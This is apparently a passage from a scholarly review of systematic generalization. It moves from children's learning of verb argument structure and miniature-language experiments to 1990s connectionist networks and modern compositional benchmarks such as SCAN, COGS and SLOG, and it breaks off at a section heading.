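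Conwell and Demuth (2007), in *Early syntactic productivity*, question whether this caution reflects a lack of grammar, because the patterns in the early experiments are easy to get wrong. Suppose a child hears a new verb without an object and wants to add one. If the verb works like "hit", the subject stays where it is, so "The girl is hitting" becomes "The girl is hitting the ball". If it works like "roll", the old subject becomes the object, so "The ball rolled" becomes "The girl rolled the ball". A child who is unsure what the verb means has good reason not to guess.

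Conwell and Demuth chose the dative alternation instead, because three-year-olds hear and use both of its patterns. They built a Lego conveyor belt and a Lego catapult to move a cup or a key to a toy named Petey or Toby, and called the two actions "pilking" and "gorping". Of sixteen children, all about three years old, half heard only the pattern "You pilked the cup to Toby" and half heard only "You pilked Toby the cup". The experimenter then asked the children to tell their parent what they had done. Of their 220 sentences with the new verbs, only one used the pattern that the child had not heard.

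After small changes to the task, three-year-olds did use the new verbs in the other pattern, with a preference for the one with "to". Their failure to do so in the first version was therefore poor evidence of what children of this age know, and it supports Tomasello less strongly than it seems to. The same doubt applies to the results from two-year-olds.

Children also understand new verbs well before they use them freely. Conwell and Demuth describe an experiment by Letitia Naigles in which 25-month-olds heard "Big Bird is kradding Cookie Monster" and looked longer at a scene where Big Bird did something to Cookie Monster than at one where the two acted separately. Gertner and colleagues later found that 21-month-olds could work out who was acting on whom in "The duck is pilking the bunny". Perkins, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that children of 19 to 21 months take "what" to be the object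 of the unknown verb in "What is the girl gonna gorp?", even though objects in English normally follow the verb.

Those who think children generalize cautiously reply that such tasks need only a weak grasp of grammar, and the children in Gertner's study had also practiced on familiar verbs, which they could have used as a model. The verbs in the comprehension experiments were new in every pattern, so the children had not come to expect them in one pattern rather than another. By contrast, the children in Olguin and Tomasello's study had spent weeks hearing each verb used in a particular way. If people treat a familiar word's past uses as evidence of how it can be used, those weeks would have made the children more cautious.

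### What a verb's meaning tells the learner

Older children and adults extend new verbs more readily, and Pinker's group ran some of the main experiments. In their 1989 study of the dative, Gropen, Pinker and colleagues gave children and adults sentences like "pilk the book to her" and found them willing to extend the verb to "pilk her the book". They also tested whether the verb's sound mattered, since verbs that sound like "donate" usually can't be used in the second pattern. Adults rated that pattern higher with short, native-sounding invented verbs such as "norp" and "pell" than with Latin-sounding ones such as "orgulate" and "dorfinize". Seven-year-olds were also more willing to produce it with the short verbs, but a second group of children, who did a slightly different task, showed no such preference.

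The group's next study concerned verbs for moving a substance to a place. People say "pour water into the glass" but not "pour the glass with water", and "fill the glass with water" but not "fill water into the glass", even though both verbs can describe the same event. Gropen, Pinker and colleagues (1991) explained the difference in *Affectedness and direct objects* with a linking rule, a principle that connects a verb's meaning to its grammar. Under this rule, the object is whatever the verb's main event changes. "Pour" specifies how the water moves, downward in a stream, so the water is the object. "Fill" specifies what happens to the glass, and the water's movement is only the means, so the glass is the object.

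This could easily be circular, because pouring water into a glass also changes the glass, and filling a glass also moves water. Gropen and colleagues avoid the circularity by asking which part of the event the verb restricts. A verb that applies only to a certain manner of moving must be about moving, and a verb that applies only to a certain change of state must be about that change.

Gropen and colleagues tested the rule in three experiments on adults and on children from three years and four months to nine years and four months. Participants learned invented verbs for actions in which items went onto a surface or into a container. The experimenter said only "this is mooping", which gives no hint about the verb's direct object. Participants then described such actions, and the researchers recorded which direct object they used. When the items moved in a special way, such as zigzagging,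 people more often chose the items, as in "mooping the beads". When the surface or container changed its shape, color or fullness, they more often chose that instead.

Nobody had used "moop" in either pattern, so for the learner every cell in the verb's row was empty. People still preferred one cell to the other, and their preference depended on what they had seen. They generalized from very little data, but they did so selectively.

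### Errors and Pinker's two layers of rules

Children also fill cells that adults leave empty. The psycholinguist Melissa Bowerman recorded her daughters' speech on tape and in diaries from about age one, and kept noting certain errors into their teens. The following examples come from her records.

| What the child said | Age (years;months) | Usual adult form |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't say me that" | 2;6 | Don't say that to me |
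| "I said her no" | 3;1 | I said no to her |
| "Can I fill some salt into the bear?" | 5;0 | Can I fill the bear with some salt? |
| "he disappeared the green one" | 7;5 | he made the green one disappear |
| "Shall I whisper you something?" | 7;8 | Shall I whisper something to you? |

Diaries are good evidence that such errors occur but poor evidence of how often, since parents write down what they find striking. Bowerman and Croft report in *The Acquisition of the English Causative Alternation* that errors of the "disappeared" kind were by far the most frequent and persistent. One of the girls said "Salt clings it together" at age twelve.

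The errors matter because Baker, who described the paradox about exceptions, had predicted that children would not make them. Watkins (1987), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, explains that Baker distinguished benign errors from embarrassing ones. "Falled" is benign because the child can discover the correct form, "fell", from adult speech. "I said her no" is embarrassing because adult speech contains no exact counterpart to replace it. Baker thought inborn constraints kept children from ever making embarrassing errors, but Bowerman's daughters made many of them.

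Pinker's first solution, in 1984, was that children start with a rule that is too general and gradually attach conditions to it. For the dative, the verb must describe putting something into somebody's possession. This condition explains why nobody says "Jim washed Susan the dishes", because Susan doesn't get the dishes. It doesn't explain "say" and "whisper", which describe giving somebody information, just as "tell" does, but don't fit the pattern.

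In 1989 Pinker therefore divided the rule into two layers. A *broad-range rule* states what a verb must be able to mean before the pattern is possible. For the dative, this rule turns "cause a thing to go to a person" into "cause a person to have a thing". A verb that meets this condition also needs a *narrow-range rule*, which allows the pattern for one small class of verbs with similar meanings. Verbs of giving, such as "give" and "hand", have such a rule. Verbs for moving along with a thing, such as "pull" and "carry", do not, and neither do verbs for manners of speaking, such as "shout". "Pull him the box" is therefore not allowed, even though it satisfies the broad-range rule.

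Children form both layers together. They learn the broad rule by comparing all the verbs they have heard in both patterns, but they extend a pattern to another verb only if they have already heard some verb of the same class in both. A child who has heard "give" in both patterns can therefore take "hand" from one pattern and use it in the other, but can't infer anything about "carry". This works only if the child divides verbs into the right classes, and Pinker attributed much of that ability to inborn knowledge.

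If the rules are right from the start, the errors need another explanation, and Pinker gave two. The first is that speakers of any age sometimes use the broad rule to coin a form on the spot, perhaps because they lack a better word, without adding it to their grammar. The second is that the child has misunderstood the verb. A girl who thinks "fill" describes a way of moving things, as "pour" does, will follow a correct linking rule and say "fill some salt into the bear". She will stop once she notices that people also use "fill" when nobody pours anything.

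The theory has drawn objections because it is precise about which gaps a child should fill. Watkins notes that "choose" meets Pinker's conditions but does not alternate, while "radio" and "xerox" alternate without meeting them. Others have doubted that a child would learn to separate telling from shouting, since the two can look alike. Adults also break the rules. Linguists have found sentences such as "a kind few came forward and whispered me the answer", and Christiane Fellbaum found over a thousand uses of "donate" in the forbidden pattern on the web. Some of those writers may not have been native speakers, but people evidently use "donate" this way more often than textbooks suggest.

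### Verb classes against familiarity

The main alternative to Pinker's classes requires no knowledge of meaning. According to the *entrenchment* hypothesis of Martin Braine and Patricia Brooks, each time a learner hears a verb in one pattern, the learner thinks it a little less likely that adults use it in others. Learners should therefore notice that a common verb like "say" is missing from a pattern sooner than they would for a rarer verb like "screech".

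Ambridge, Pine and colleagues (2012), in *The Roles of Verb Semantics, Entrenchment, and Morphophonology*, tested both ideas together. Adults and children aged five to six and nine to ten rated grammatical dative sentences and errors such as "Marge pulled Homer the box". The sentences contained either English verbs of different frequencies or invented verbs whose meanings put them in one of Pinker's classes. If the classes matter, people should reject an invented verb in the wrong pattern even though they had not heard the verb before the experiment.

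In every age group, people found an error worse the more common the verb was. Ambridge and colleagues report sensitivity to the narrow classes only for the adults. Adults rejected invented verbs in patterns that the classes rule out, and they also respected the restriction on Latin-sounding verbs.

For another alternation, children respect the classes much earlier. Brooks and Tomasello taught children invented verbs for moving in a particular manner, like "spin", and in a particular direction, like "ascend". English allows "spin the ball" but not "ascend the ball" to mean making it go up. Children from about four and a half were more willing to give the spinning verb an object than the ascending verb, but a group aged about two and a half was not. In 2008 Ambridge and colleagues found that five- and six-year-olds rejected "The funny clown meeked Bart" when "meek" meant a way of laughing.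 Frequency also mattered, since the children found "laughed Bart" worse than "giggled Bart", and "giggled Bart" worse than the sentence with the invented verb.

The experiments support a weaker version of Pinker's solution. Speakers learn narrow classes of verbs, but they seem to learn those for the dative late, and something outside his rules also makes them cautious. The experiments may make this learning look later than it is, because a child who has just met an invented verb may not grasp the fine point of meaning that determines its class.

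The effect of frequency means that people, like the ideal learners of the previous section, become less willing to accept a withheld combination as they gain experience of the word. But it doesn't show which uses of the word they count as evidence. Under entrenchment, any use of the verb counts. Under *preemption*, a hypothesis that Adele Goldberg has defended, a use counts only if the speaker could have used the missing form to say the same thing. "Homer screeched the instructions to Lisa" is evidence against "Homer screeched Lisa the instructions" on both accounts. "Homer screeched the instructions" is evidence only under entrenchment, because it doesn't mention Lisa.

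Entrenchment and preemption are hard to separate in ordinary English, because a common verb tends to be common in all its patterns. In a study of seventeen verbs by Anatol Stefanowitsch, a verb's overall frequency predicted how bad adults found the error, and its frequency in the competing pattern did not. This result favors entrenchment, but only an experimenter who controls all of the learner's data can separate the two.

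### Miniature languages

With a miniature language, the experimenter can control which word combinations learners hear and leave many of them out. Schuler, Reeder and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Zipfian Frequency Variations on Category Formation*, taught adults a language of nonsense words without meanings. Each sentence had a core of three words. There were three choices for the first word, four for the second and three for the third, which makes 36 possible cores. The learners heard 19 of these and later rated sentences built on the other 17.

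The 17 missing strings were 47 percent of those possible, but the learners heard 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a middle word and a neighbor. Three of the four middle words appeared beside every possible neighbor on each side. The four missing pairs all involved the fourth middle word, which appeared in only one core, repeated 18 times.

In earlier experiments with the same design and equally frequent words, Reeder and colleagues found that adults generalized fully from a sample of this density. When the middle words shared fewer neighbors, adults still generalized, but less confidently. Schuler and colleagues found that people still learn this way when word frequencies are uneven, as in real languages, with some words about seven times as frequent as others. They concluded that people judge a missing combination against how often they have heard the word overall. When a word is rare, a missing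 combination is weak evidence that the combination is not allowed, as the calculation about "otter" in the previous section also implies.

What people do with one word also depends on how the other words behave. In 2008 Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus taught adults a language with two ways of describing an action, verb–subject–object and verb–object–subject followed by the particle "ka". The two meant exactly the same. Perek and Goldberg (2015), in *Generalizing beyond the input*, describe the three experiments:

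- Of twelve verbs, four appeared in both patterns and eight in only one. Learners mostly kept the one-pattern verbs where they had heard them.
- With eight verbs in both patterns and four in only one, learners tended much more strongly to use every verb in both.
- In the last experiment, one group heard eight verbs that all alternated, with the "ka" pattern seven times as common as the other. They used both patterns in about that ratio, even for verbs they had never heard. Another group heard seven verbs only in the "ka" pattern and one only in the other, and they kept each verb in its place.

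In a follow-up, *Higher order inference in verb argument structure acquisition*, Wonnacott, Perfors and Tenenbaum taught one group a language in which all eight verbs alternated between two patterns, and another group a language in which none did. Just before the test, both groups heard a new verb four times in one pattern. The group whose verbs alternated still used it in both patterns, but the other group used it only in the pattern they had heard.

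The learners also had to use two verbs that they had never heard in a sentence. In the alternating language, 7 of 12 learners used both patterns with both verbs, compared with only 1 of 13 in the other language. The remaining twelve chose one pattern for each verb and kept to it, and six of them chose different patterns for the two verbs. They had no evidence about these verbs, but they had learned that each verb in this language keeps to one pattern, and they applied this to the new ones. The model with bags of marbles predicts this result, although the human learners also favored verb–subject–object order, a preference the model lacked.

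Languages rarely have two patterns with the same meaning, and learners of such a language may be cautious about using a verb in a new pattern because they gain nothing by switching. Perek and Goldberg gave the two patterns different uses. They taught 42 students six invented verbs. One word order used two nouns ("the rabbit the monkey mooped"), while the other referred to the monkey with a pronoun ("him the rabbit mooped"). The test questions made one order more natural than the other, and students tended to choose the more natural order even for verbs they had heard only in the other one. They did this most readily when a third of the verbs had appeared in both orders during training, but they did it to some extent even when none had.

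Adults know that English verbs don't differ in whether they can take pronouns, so this may not have been a fair test of caution. Perek and Goldberg (2017), in *Linguistic generalization on the basis of function*, avoided this problem by using one word order for actions with a strong effect on the victim and another for actions with a weak effect. English doesn't use word order to express this contrast. People again used verbs in a new order when it fitted the scene, whether or not any verb had appeared in both orders during training, as Gropen's participants did with "moop". Conversely, Conwell and Snedeker (2024), in *Semantic Cues Facilitate Structural Generalizations in Artificial Language Learning*, note that most miniature languages pair meanings and patterns at random, which removes a cue that helps adults generalize.

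Perek and Goldberg then changed one of the six verbs. Learners heard it in the same order for both strong and weak effects, so it sometimes appeared in the "wrong" order even though the right one was available. This one change made learners much more cautious with that verb and with the other familiar verbs, but they still chose an order by meaning for entirely new verbs.

That is preemption, but the design did not rule out entrenchment. In *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*, Samara and colleagues (2023) separated the two in five experiments with adults and children. Learners heard words combined with particles and later rated combinations that had never occurred. In one condition, the training included a competing form with the same meaning as the missing combination. In the other, learners heard the word only in utterances with a different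 meaning. In all five experiments, when there was a competing form, learners rated the missing combination lower than the same combination with a new word. They showed no such effect without a competing form, and three experiments gave positive evidence that there was none.

A few laboratory sessions cannot rule out a slow effect of entrenchment over years of hearing English, and Stefanowitsch's ratings still need explaining. But if Samara and colleagues are right, people do not treat every absence as evidence, which partly resolves a difficulty about withheld combinations. The ideal learner of the previous section counted the absence of the sixteenth combination as evidence against it, whereas a person would do so only after hearing something else in its place. People hear "donate a book to them" in place of "donate them a book", but a child who hears "otter" only as an object hears no rival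 way of making it a subject, so she can hear the word for years and still be willing to use it as one.

### Counting filled gaps

People thus generalize widely with nouns but selectively with verbs. The difference has to do with why the gaps in what they hear usually occur. Nearly any English noun can be a subject or an object, so when a learner hasn't heard a noun in one of those positions, it is almost always an accident of the sample. When a learner hasn't heard a verb in a particular pattern, that may also be an accident, as with a new verb like "text", or the language may not allow the pattern, as with "donate", and the learner has to work out which.

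A test that withholds only allowed combinations cannot detect this second skill. Suppose a language allows six of ten empty cells and forbids the other four. One learner fills all ten, like a child who never stops saying "Don't say me that". Another fills only the six, as an adult would. The usual test covers only those six, so both learners get full marks. On a test of all ten, the first learner would get six right and the second would get ten.

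Adding forbidden cells would not be enough by itself, because the learner needs some way to recognize them. People use meaning, competing forms and the behavior of other words. A language of meaningless symbols with one way to express each command provides only the behavior of other words. In the miniature language where most verbs kept to one pattern, adults mostly used those verbs only in the pattern they had heard. In the one where all verbs kept to one pattern, adults even invented restrictions for verbs they had never heard. If an experimenter confines most words to some of their positions, human learners might also leave the withheld cells empty, which the test would count as failure.

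## Tests on the small networks of the 1990s

The first networks that seemed to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn had vocabularies of a few dozen words at most, and their designers tested them by withholding sentences, not combinations of word and position. The results provide little evidence about current systems, but in arguing over them, researchers clarified how an experimenter has to withhold a combination and what a network needs to handle a combination it has not seen.

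### Withholding sentences and withholding combinations

St. John and McClelland (1988) described a network that revises its interpretation of a sentence with each new phrase. Hadley pointed out that the 1990 test withheld 250 of its 2,000 sentences, so the training set almost certainly still contained every noun in every position. If the experimenters drew the 250 at random, the chance that a given noun never appeared in a given position during training is less than 1 in 10^227.

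Withholding far more sentences at random hardly helps:

| Training sentences | Share of the language withheld | Chance that a given noun never appears in a given position |
|---|---|---|
| 1,750 | 12.5% | less than 1 in 10^227 |
| 200 | 90% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 | 95% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 20 | 99% | about 1 in 8 |

Removing 99 percent of the language's sentences at random on average empties only two or three of the twenty cells for nouns. An experimenter who chooses the sentences can empty a cell by removing the 200 that fill it, which is fewer than St. John and McClelland removed.

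Hadley made the same point about a second test, in which the network trained on 350 of 400 sentences and was tested on the other 50, chosen at random. St. John and McClelland had stressed that some agents never appeared with certain objects in training. But each word in a new pair can still be in a familiar position, so handling the pair requires only weak systematicity.

Hadley raised a similar objection to the work of the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman. Elman trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word. The network takes in one word at a time, along with a copy of its internal state from the previous step, which gives it some memory of earlier words. In one experiment it learned to predict what kind of word would follow, and its internal states for nouns and verbs formed separate clusters. In another, training began with 10,000 simple sentences made from ten nouns and twelve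 verbs. Even if every verb could occur with or without an object, these words yield at most 10 × 12 × 10 + 10 × 12 = 1,320 different sentences. Each would therefore appear more than seven times on average in a single pass, so the training data almost certainly included every word in every position it could occupy.

Hadley also doubted that children experience anything like this training. St. John and McClelland's network needed over 300,000 training steps before it began to master the passive. Elman's network went through its 10,000 simple sentences five times before it was trained on any with relative clauses.

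### The replies of 1994

Connectionists answered Hadley by redrawing his scale as well as by building new networks. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, proposed six levels, according to what is new in the test sentences:

- Level 0: nothing.
- Level 1: the sentence, but not the position of any symbol in it.
- Level 2: the position of a familiar symbol.
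- Level 3: a symbol that never appeared in training.
- Level 4: the depth to which sentences nest inside one another.
- Level 5: both a symbol and the depth of nesting.

Niklasson and van Gelder thought level 3 was more demanding than Hadley's strong systematicity, and they built a network to reach it. The network converted formulas of logic into equivalent ones, such as "if p then q" into "not p, or q". Four symbols, p, q, r and s, give 288 such conversions. After training on the 126 that do not contain s, the network correctly carried out all 162 that do. In a second experiment, they removed only the formulas with s to the left of a connective such as "or", which left 168 for training, and the network again made no mistakes. Both results held in five runs with different starting weights.

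A separate network produced a numerical code for each symbol, and before the test the experimenters gave that network the new symbol, s, along with the information that s is a proposition. Niklasson and van Gelder defended this by pointing out that nobody could use a new word such as "zork" properly without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb. This is reasonable, since a child who hears "this is an otter" gets similar help from "an". But it means that the network being tested did not have to learn what kind of symbol s was from how it was used. The test of new positions also fell well short of the incompleteness requirement, because the experimenters withheld only one of the eight possible combinations of four symbols and two sides of a connective.

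Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater first asked what counts as a position. If it is just a grammatical role, "John" has the same position in "John loves Mary" and "Bill thinks John loves Mary". Christiansen pointed out in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds* (1994) that the difference between weak and quasi-systematicity then disappears. Christiansen and Chater defined a word's position by the smallest clause or verb phrase around it, however deep in the sentence. If "Mary" occurs even once as an object in training, the object position is no longer new for it. By this definition, the looser standard that Wold and colleagues later adopted, which lets a word appear in the same role inside a different embedded sentence, doesn't test new positions.

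Christiansen and Chater then trained a simple recurrent network on a small grammar with ten nouns. They kept "girl" and "girls" out of possessive phrases such as "Mary's girls", and "boy" and "boys" out of phrases joined by "and". In Christiansen's version of the experiment, after the words "Mary says that John and boy" (the language has no articles), the network correctly predicted a plural verb, although only singular verbs had followed "boy" in training. It still did so when "from town" was added. But it did not predict "boy" after "John and", or "girls" after "Mary's".

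Hadley objected that a network that predicts only the nouns it has already seen in a position has not generalized the others to that position. Phillips, in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, added that predicting a plural verb after "John and boy" proves nothing about "boy", because the network predicts some noun after "John and" and a plural verb after whichever noun appears. The network still predicts a plural verb after "John and boy from town", which shows that it has learned something about "and" but doesn't answer Phillips's objection.

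Christiansen replied that a child who had never heard "boy" after "and" would not predict it there either, at least not from syntax alone. He based this on experiments in which Pinker's group and others taught children invented verbs such as "pilk". He took them to show that children extend a word to a new pattern only with strong cues from meaning and context. Hadley had cited the same experiments in the first of his 1994 articles, so both sides were already drawing on work by Pinker's group in the year when the phrase "significant fraction" entered the debate. Christiansen also quotes that phrase from Hadley's first article, whereas Hadley's own group traced the definition to the later reply.

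The reply is weaker than it looks, because the experiments tested verbs and the network had failed on nouns. When Tomasello and Olguin taught toddlers new nouns, most of the toddlers used them in new roles. However, those children knew what the nouns referred to, while the network had no information about what words meant.

### A network with roles built in

Hadley and Hayward built a network to meet the challenge. Its language had twelve names, eight verbs and the word "who", as in "Jane sees Bill who likes Mary". They generated 100 training sets of 1,370 sentences each from more than a million candidates. Only four of the names appeared as both subject and object, and each of the other eight appeared in only one position.

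The training sets covered the simple sentences more fully than these figures suggest. If the eight restricted names divide evenly between subjects and objects, eight names can be subjects and eight can be objects, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 simple sentences. Any other division gives fewer. Each training set had some 1,030 simple sentences, about three quarters of its sentences, and none occurred more than twice, so each set must have contained practically all 512. Hadley and Hayward therefore withheld hardly any simple sentences except those that contained one of the eight withheld combinations of word and position, whereas St. John and McClelland had withheld hundreds of sentences but no such combinations.

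Three kinds of node do most of the work in the network:

- *Concept nodes* stand for people and actions, such as Jane or seeing.
- *Role nodes* stand for the parts in an event: the agent, the action and the patient, who undergoes the action.
- *Binding nodes* link concepts to roles, with one node for each suitable pair. A binding node switches on only when it receives activity from both its concept and its role, and it then records, for example, that Jane is the agent.

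During training, the experimenters activated the complete meaning of each sentence while presenting its words one at a time. The network strengthened links between nodes that were active together, without correction of its errors, and so learned which concept each word stands for and that the roles come in the order agent, action, patient.

If "Jane" appeared only as a subject in training and the network now receives "Bill sees Jane", the agent role becomes active first, "Bill" activates the concept of Bill, and the binding node between them switches on. The action role then becomes active and binds to seeing. Finally, the patient role becomes active, "Jane" activates the concept of Jane, and the binding node between them switches on for the first time. The network interpreted all 6,006 test sentences correctly after training on each of the 100 sets. About 2,000 of these sentences had a name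 in a new position, and some had relative clauses nested three deep, although training had included only one level.

Much of this success was built in. Every person's concept node had connections to the agent and patient roles before training began, and training did not change them. The network therefore never had to learn that someone who acts can also be acted on. If the language had forbidden "Jane" as an object, training could not have taught the network to reject it.

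Hadley and Hayward attributed the network's ability to "the combinatorial power of binding nodes" together with the links it had learned, and stressed that training the links to the roles was crucial. They described the network as a synthesis of connectionist methods with the classical idea that a complex representation contains its parts, and did not claim to have refuted Fodor and Pylyshyn. Hadley had earlier objected that St. John and McClelland's training presupposed structured representations of events, and so conceded one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main claims, but the same objection applies to his own network.

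Hadley and Hayward's network may still be a fair model of the child at the zoo. If she can already imagine an otter chasing or being chased, she only has to learn the word and English word order. But the number of words missing from some position hardly matters for such a learner. The network should do just as well if each of the twelve names appears in only one position during training, so withholding a larger fraction would not make the test harder for it.

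### Why standard networks had to see every word in every position

Phillips worked out why networks without such wiring tend to fail. The simplest structure with two positions is an ordered pair, such as (John, Mary) for "John loves Mary". In Phillips's tests each word has its own input unit, so all pairs of words start out equally similar. In a feedforward network, where activity passes once from input to output, one output unit detects Mary in first position and another detects her in second position. If Mary is never second in training, the correct output of the second-position unit is always "off", so the network gets no examples of when that unit should switch on. What the network has learned about Mary in first position is stored in other connections.

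A simple recurrent network can avoid this, because words in both positions pass through the same units at different times. Phillips trained one to repeat pairs of names in order, using five names, one of which never came second during training. The network got that name right in second position 76 percent of the time after training on 50 randomly drawn pairs, and every time after 200.

The network lost this ability when the task changed slightly, so that each pair was followed by a question asking for either the first or the second name. With 20 internal units, it learned all 40 training examples in every run, but it never answered correctly when the answer was the withheld name in second position.

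The reason is a short piece of algebra. Consider a single unit that should switch on when the answer is "Mary". The question adds *q*₁ to its input if it asks for the first name and *q*₂ if it asks for the second. The stored pair adds *m*₁ if Mary is first and *m*₂ if she is second. The unit switches on when the total exceeds a threshold *t*, so it needs to satisfy these conditions:

- With Mary first, *q*₁ + *m*₁ > *t* and *q*₂ + *m*₁ < *t*, so *q*₁ must be larger than *q*₂.
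- With Mary second, *q*₂ + *m*₂ > *t* and *q*₁ + *m*₂ < *t*, so *q*₂ must be larger than *q*₁.

No single intermediate unit can handle Mary in both positions, so the network needs at least two, in effect one for each position. If Mary is never second in training, the network doesn't learn how to use the unit for second position. Suitable weights exist, but the network would find them only by luck. Phillips extended the argument to several other designs of the time, including Jordan's recurrent network and Pollack's recursive memory.

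The argument assumes that the codes for words have nothing in common. Networks generalize more easily if all nouns share part of their code, as the symbols did in Niklasson and van Gelder's experiments. But Phillips insisted that the modeller must then explain where the shared part comes from. He also admitted that nobody knows exactly how far people generalize, but a lower bound is enough for the argument. If people manage at least strong systematicity, as Phillips inferred partly from experiments on human subjects, a network that can't is not a good model of them.

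Hadley and Hayward's network avoids the problem because words reach all the roles through a shared node, so what it learns for one position carries over to the others. *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism* (Phillips, 1994) had achieved the same effect with a tensor, a grid of numbers that stores each word's code multiplied by a code for its role. If the role codes are (1, 0) for agent and (0, 1) for patient, the grid has John's code in one column and Mary's in the other. To find the patient, the network reads the second column, whatever name it contains. The network had to learn its role codes, and they needed long training to become distinct enough to keep the columns separate.

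Phillips trained this network on 20 sentences and questions about them, such as who performed the action. When none of the five nouns appeared as both agent and patient in training, the network answered 92 percent of the questions about new combinations correctly. When three or more nouns appeared as both, it answered all of the questions correctly. It also accepted nouns in the position of the verb, so Phillips suggested that it was "too systematic". A test using only new combinations that the grammar allows would have missed this fault.

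### Filling a gap from similar words

In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman showed that a simple recurrent network without built-in grammatical roles could handle a noun in a role where it had never seen that noun. His artificial language had 1,030 possible sentences, and some of its nouns were much rarer than others. A random sample of 1,000 sentences contained only about 30 percent of the possible ones, and it took roughly half a million before all were likely to appear. When some words are rare, random sampling can leave out every example of a noun in a particular role, which almost never happens when all words are equally common. Elman easily found a sample of 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never an object.

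In this language, only words for people can follow "talk to". After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network predicted other words for people much more strongly than "boy" after "girl talks to". After 10,000 steps it predicted "boy" as well. Elman attributes this to the many other contexts that "boy" shares with "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", such as being the subject of "eat". In his account, these shared contexts led the network to represent the words similarly, so it also predicted "boy" as an object.

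With much more training on the same kind of data, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. Each time it predicted "boy" and another word came instead, the error served as indirect negative evidence. Elman adds that the network is less likely to extend a frequent word to a position where it has never appeared. He regarded the network's change as a strength, because a learner of English also has to discover that "she disappeared the ice" is wrong. But "boy" was grammatical as an object, so a test of systematic generalization would have counted the change as a failure. The network's score would have depended on when training stopped, as it does for the ideal learner that weighs whether an exception is worth making.

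Elman's result is compatible with Phillips's analysis. In a prediction task, one output unit stands for "boy" in every position, so the network can reuse what it has learned, whereas Phillips's question task requires separate units. But sharing an output unit does not guarantee success, since Christiansen's network had one and still failed to predict "boy" after "and".

The incompleteness requirement affects these networks very differently. In Elman's training data, one noun never appeared as an object, and the network inferred that use from other nouns. If most nouns had never appeared as objects, it would have had little evidence for this inference. The adults who learned miniature languages also judged a missing combination by how other words behaved, as well as by how often they had heard the word. Hadley and Hayward's network doesn't use evidence from other nouns, so it doesn't depend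 on how complete that evidence is. Withholding a large fraction of combinations therefore favours networks with built-in roles over networks that infer a word's uses from similar words, even though inferring from similar words is closer to what those adults did.

The psychologist Gary Marcus posed a harder problem, in which the word itself is new. People who read "A rose is a rose" and "A frog is a frog" can immediately complete "A blicket is a" with "blicket". Marcus argued that standard networks cannot, because the unit for "blicket" was never active during training. Elman did not consider this a flaw. He compared such a network to a cat raised without seeing horizontal stripes, whose brain develops no cells that respond to them.

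Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, agreed with Marcus that network training could not explain the human ability to find general patterns, but mainly because people do it within seconds, even in nonsense such as "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose". Hadley argued that connections between brain cells cannot reorganize so quickly. He concluded that people must be using skills they acquired earlier, which a network starting from random weights does not have. He therefore considered it irrelevant whether a network could learn such patterns from the examples, and instead proposed the challenge of showing that a single network, without symbolic machinery, could complete them as a side effect of its earlier training.

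## Tests on current sequence models

Most tests of systematic generalization since 2018 have used sequence-to-sequence models, networks that read one string of symbols and write another. The models translate commands or sentences into a formal notation. Each item has one right answer, so researchers can score thousands of items automatically. With an artificial language, researchers can also choose exactly which combinations to omit from the training data, a choice that experimenters in the early 1990s often left to chance.

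### SCAN and COGS

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni set the pattern for these tests in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), which introduced a task called SCAN. The model turns commands into actions, so "look opposite left twice" becomes two left turns and a look, then the same again. In one widely used version, the training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" also appear in longer commands. The model is then tested on longer commands with "jump". Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks did very badly, and they reached the same conclusion about these networks as Hadley had about those of his day.

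The Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, processes all the words of its input together and learns which words to use when interpreting each of the others. It also fails when it learns from similar data. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports scores of about 0 to 3 percent for Transformers that had seen few or no verbs besides the original ones in longer commands.

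*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) brought the design closer to English. Models translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas that specify who did what. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test covers 21 kinds of gap in the training data, with 1,000 sentences each. In eighteen of these, a familiar word has to fill a new role. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. The other three require a new structure. In one, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" appears only as an object in training but as a subject in the test. In the other two, clauses or phrases nest more deeply than in training.

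On new sentences without such gaps, the models scored 96 to 99 percent. On sentences with gaps, a Transformer averaged 35 percent and two types of recurrent network averaged 32 and 16 percent, and all three had almost no success on the new structures. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Giving the models 100 examples of each critical word instead of one helped them with new roles for words.

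Kim and Linzen chose their gaps from research on children, citing Tomasello and Olguin for the nouns and Conwell and Demuth for the dative. The evidence for the dative is weaker, because the children in the first version of Conwell and Demuth's task almost never extended a new verb from one dative pattern to the other. Kim and Linzen state that COGS leaves out restrictions like the one on "donate", so it includes only gaps that a learner should fill.

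*Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks* (Kim, 2021), a dissertation on the same test, calls the approach a "poverty of the stimulus method". The experimenter withholds the evidence that would decide between two generalizations and observes which one the learner chooses. For this purpose a gap can be tiny, because a single missing combination may reveal a learner's bias. COGS restricts only a handful of its about 400 nouns. It therefore tests strong systematicity for a few words and does not meet the incompleteness requirement.

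Scores have since risen unevenly. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes a small network built on BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary text. The system gets every lexical category of COGS right, but none of the sentences with a subject like "the cake on the plate". SLOG, a successor to COGS, uses the same training set to test 17 further kinds of new structure. Wei's system scores 67.3 percent on it, and a parser with hand-written rules scores 70.8 percent. Two language models, T5 and LLaMA, score about 40 percent, but those figures date from 2023 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A model trained on much of the web will also have seen "hedgehog" used as an object before the test, so combinations meant to be new may not be new to it.

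### Eight verbs and two commands

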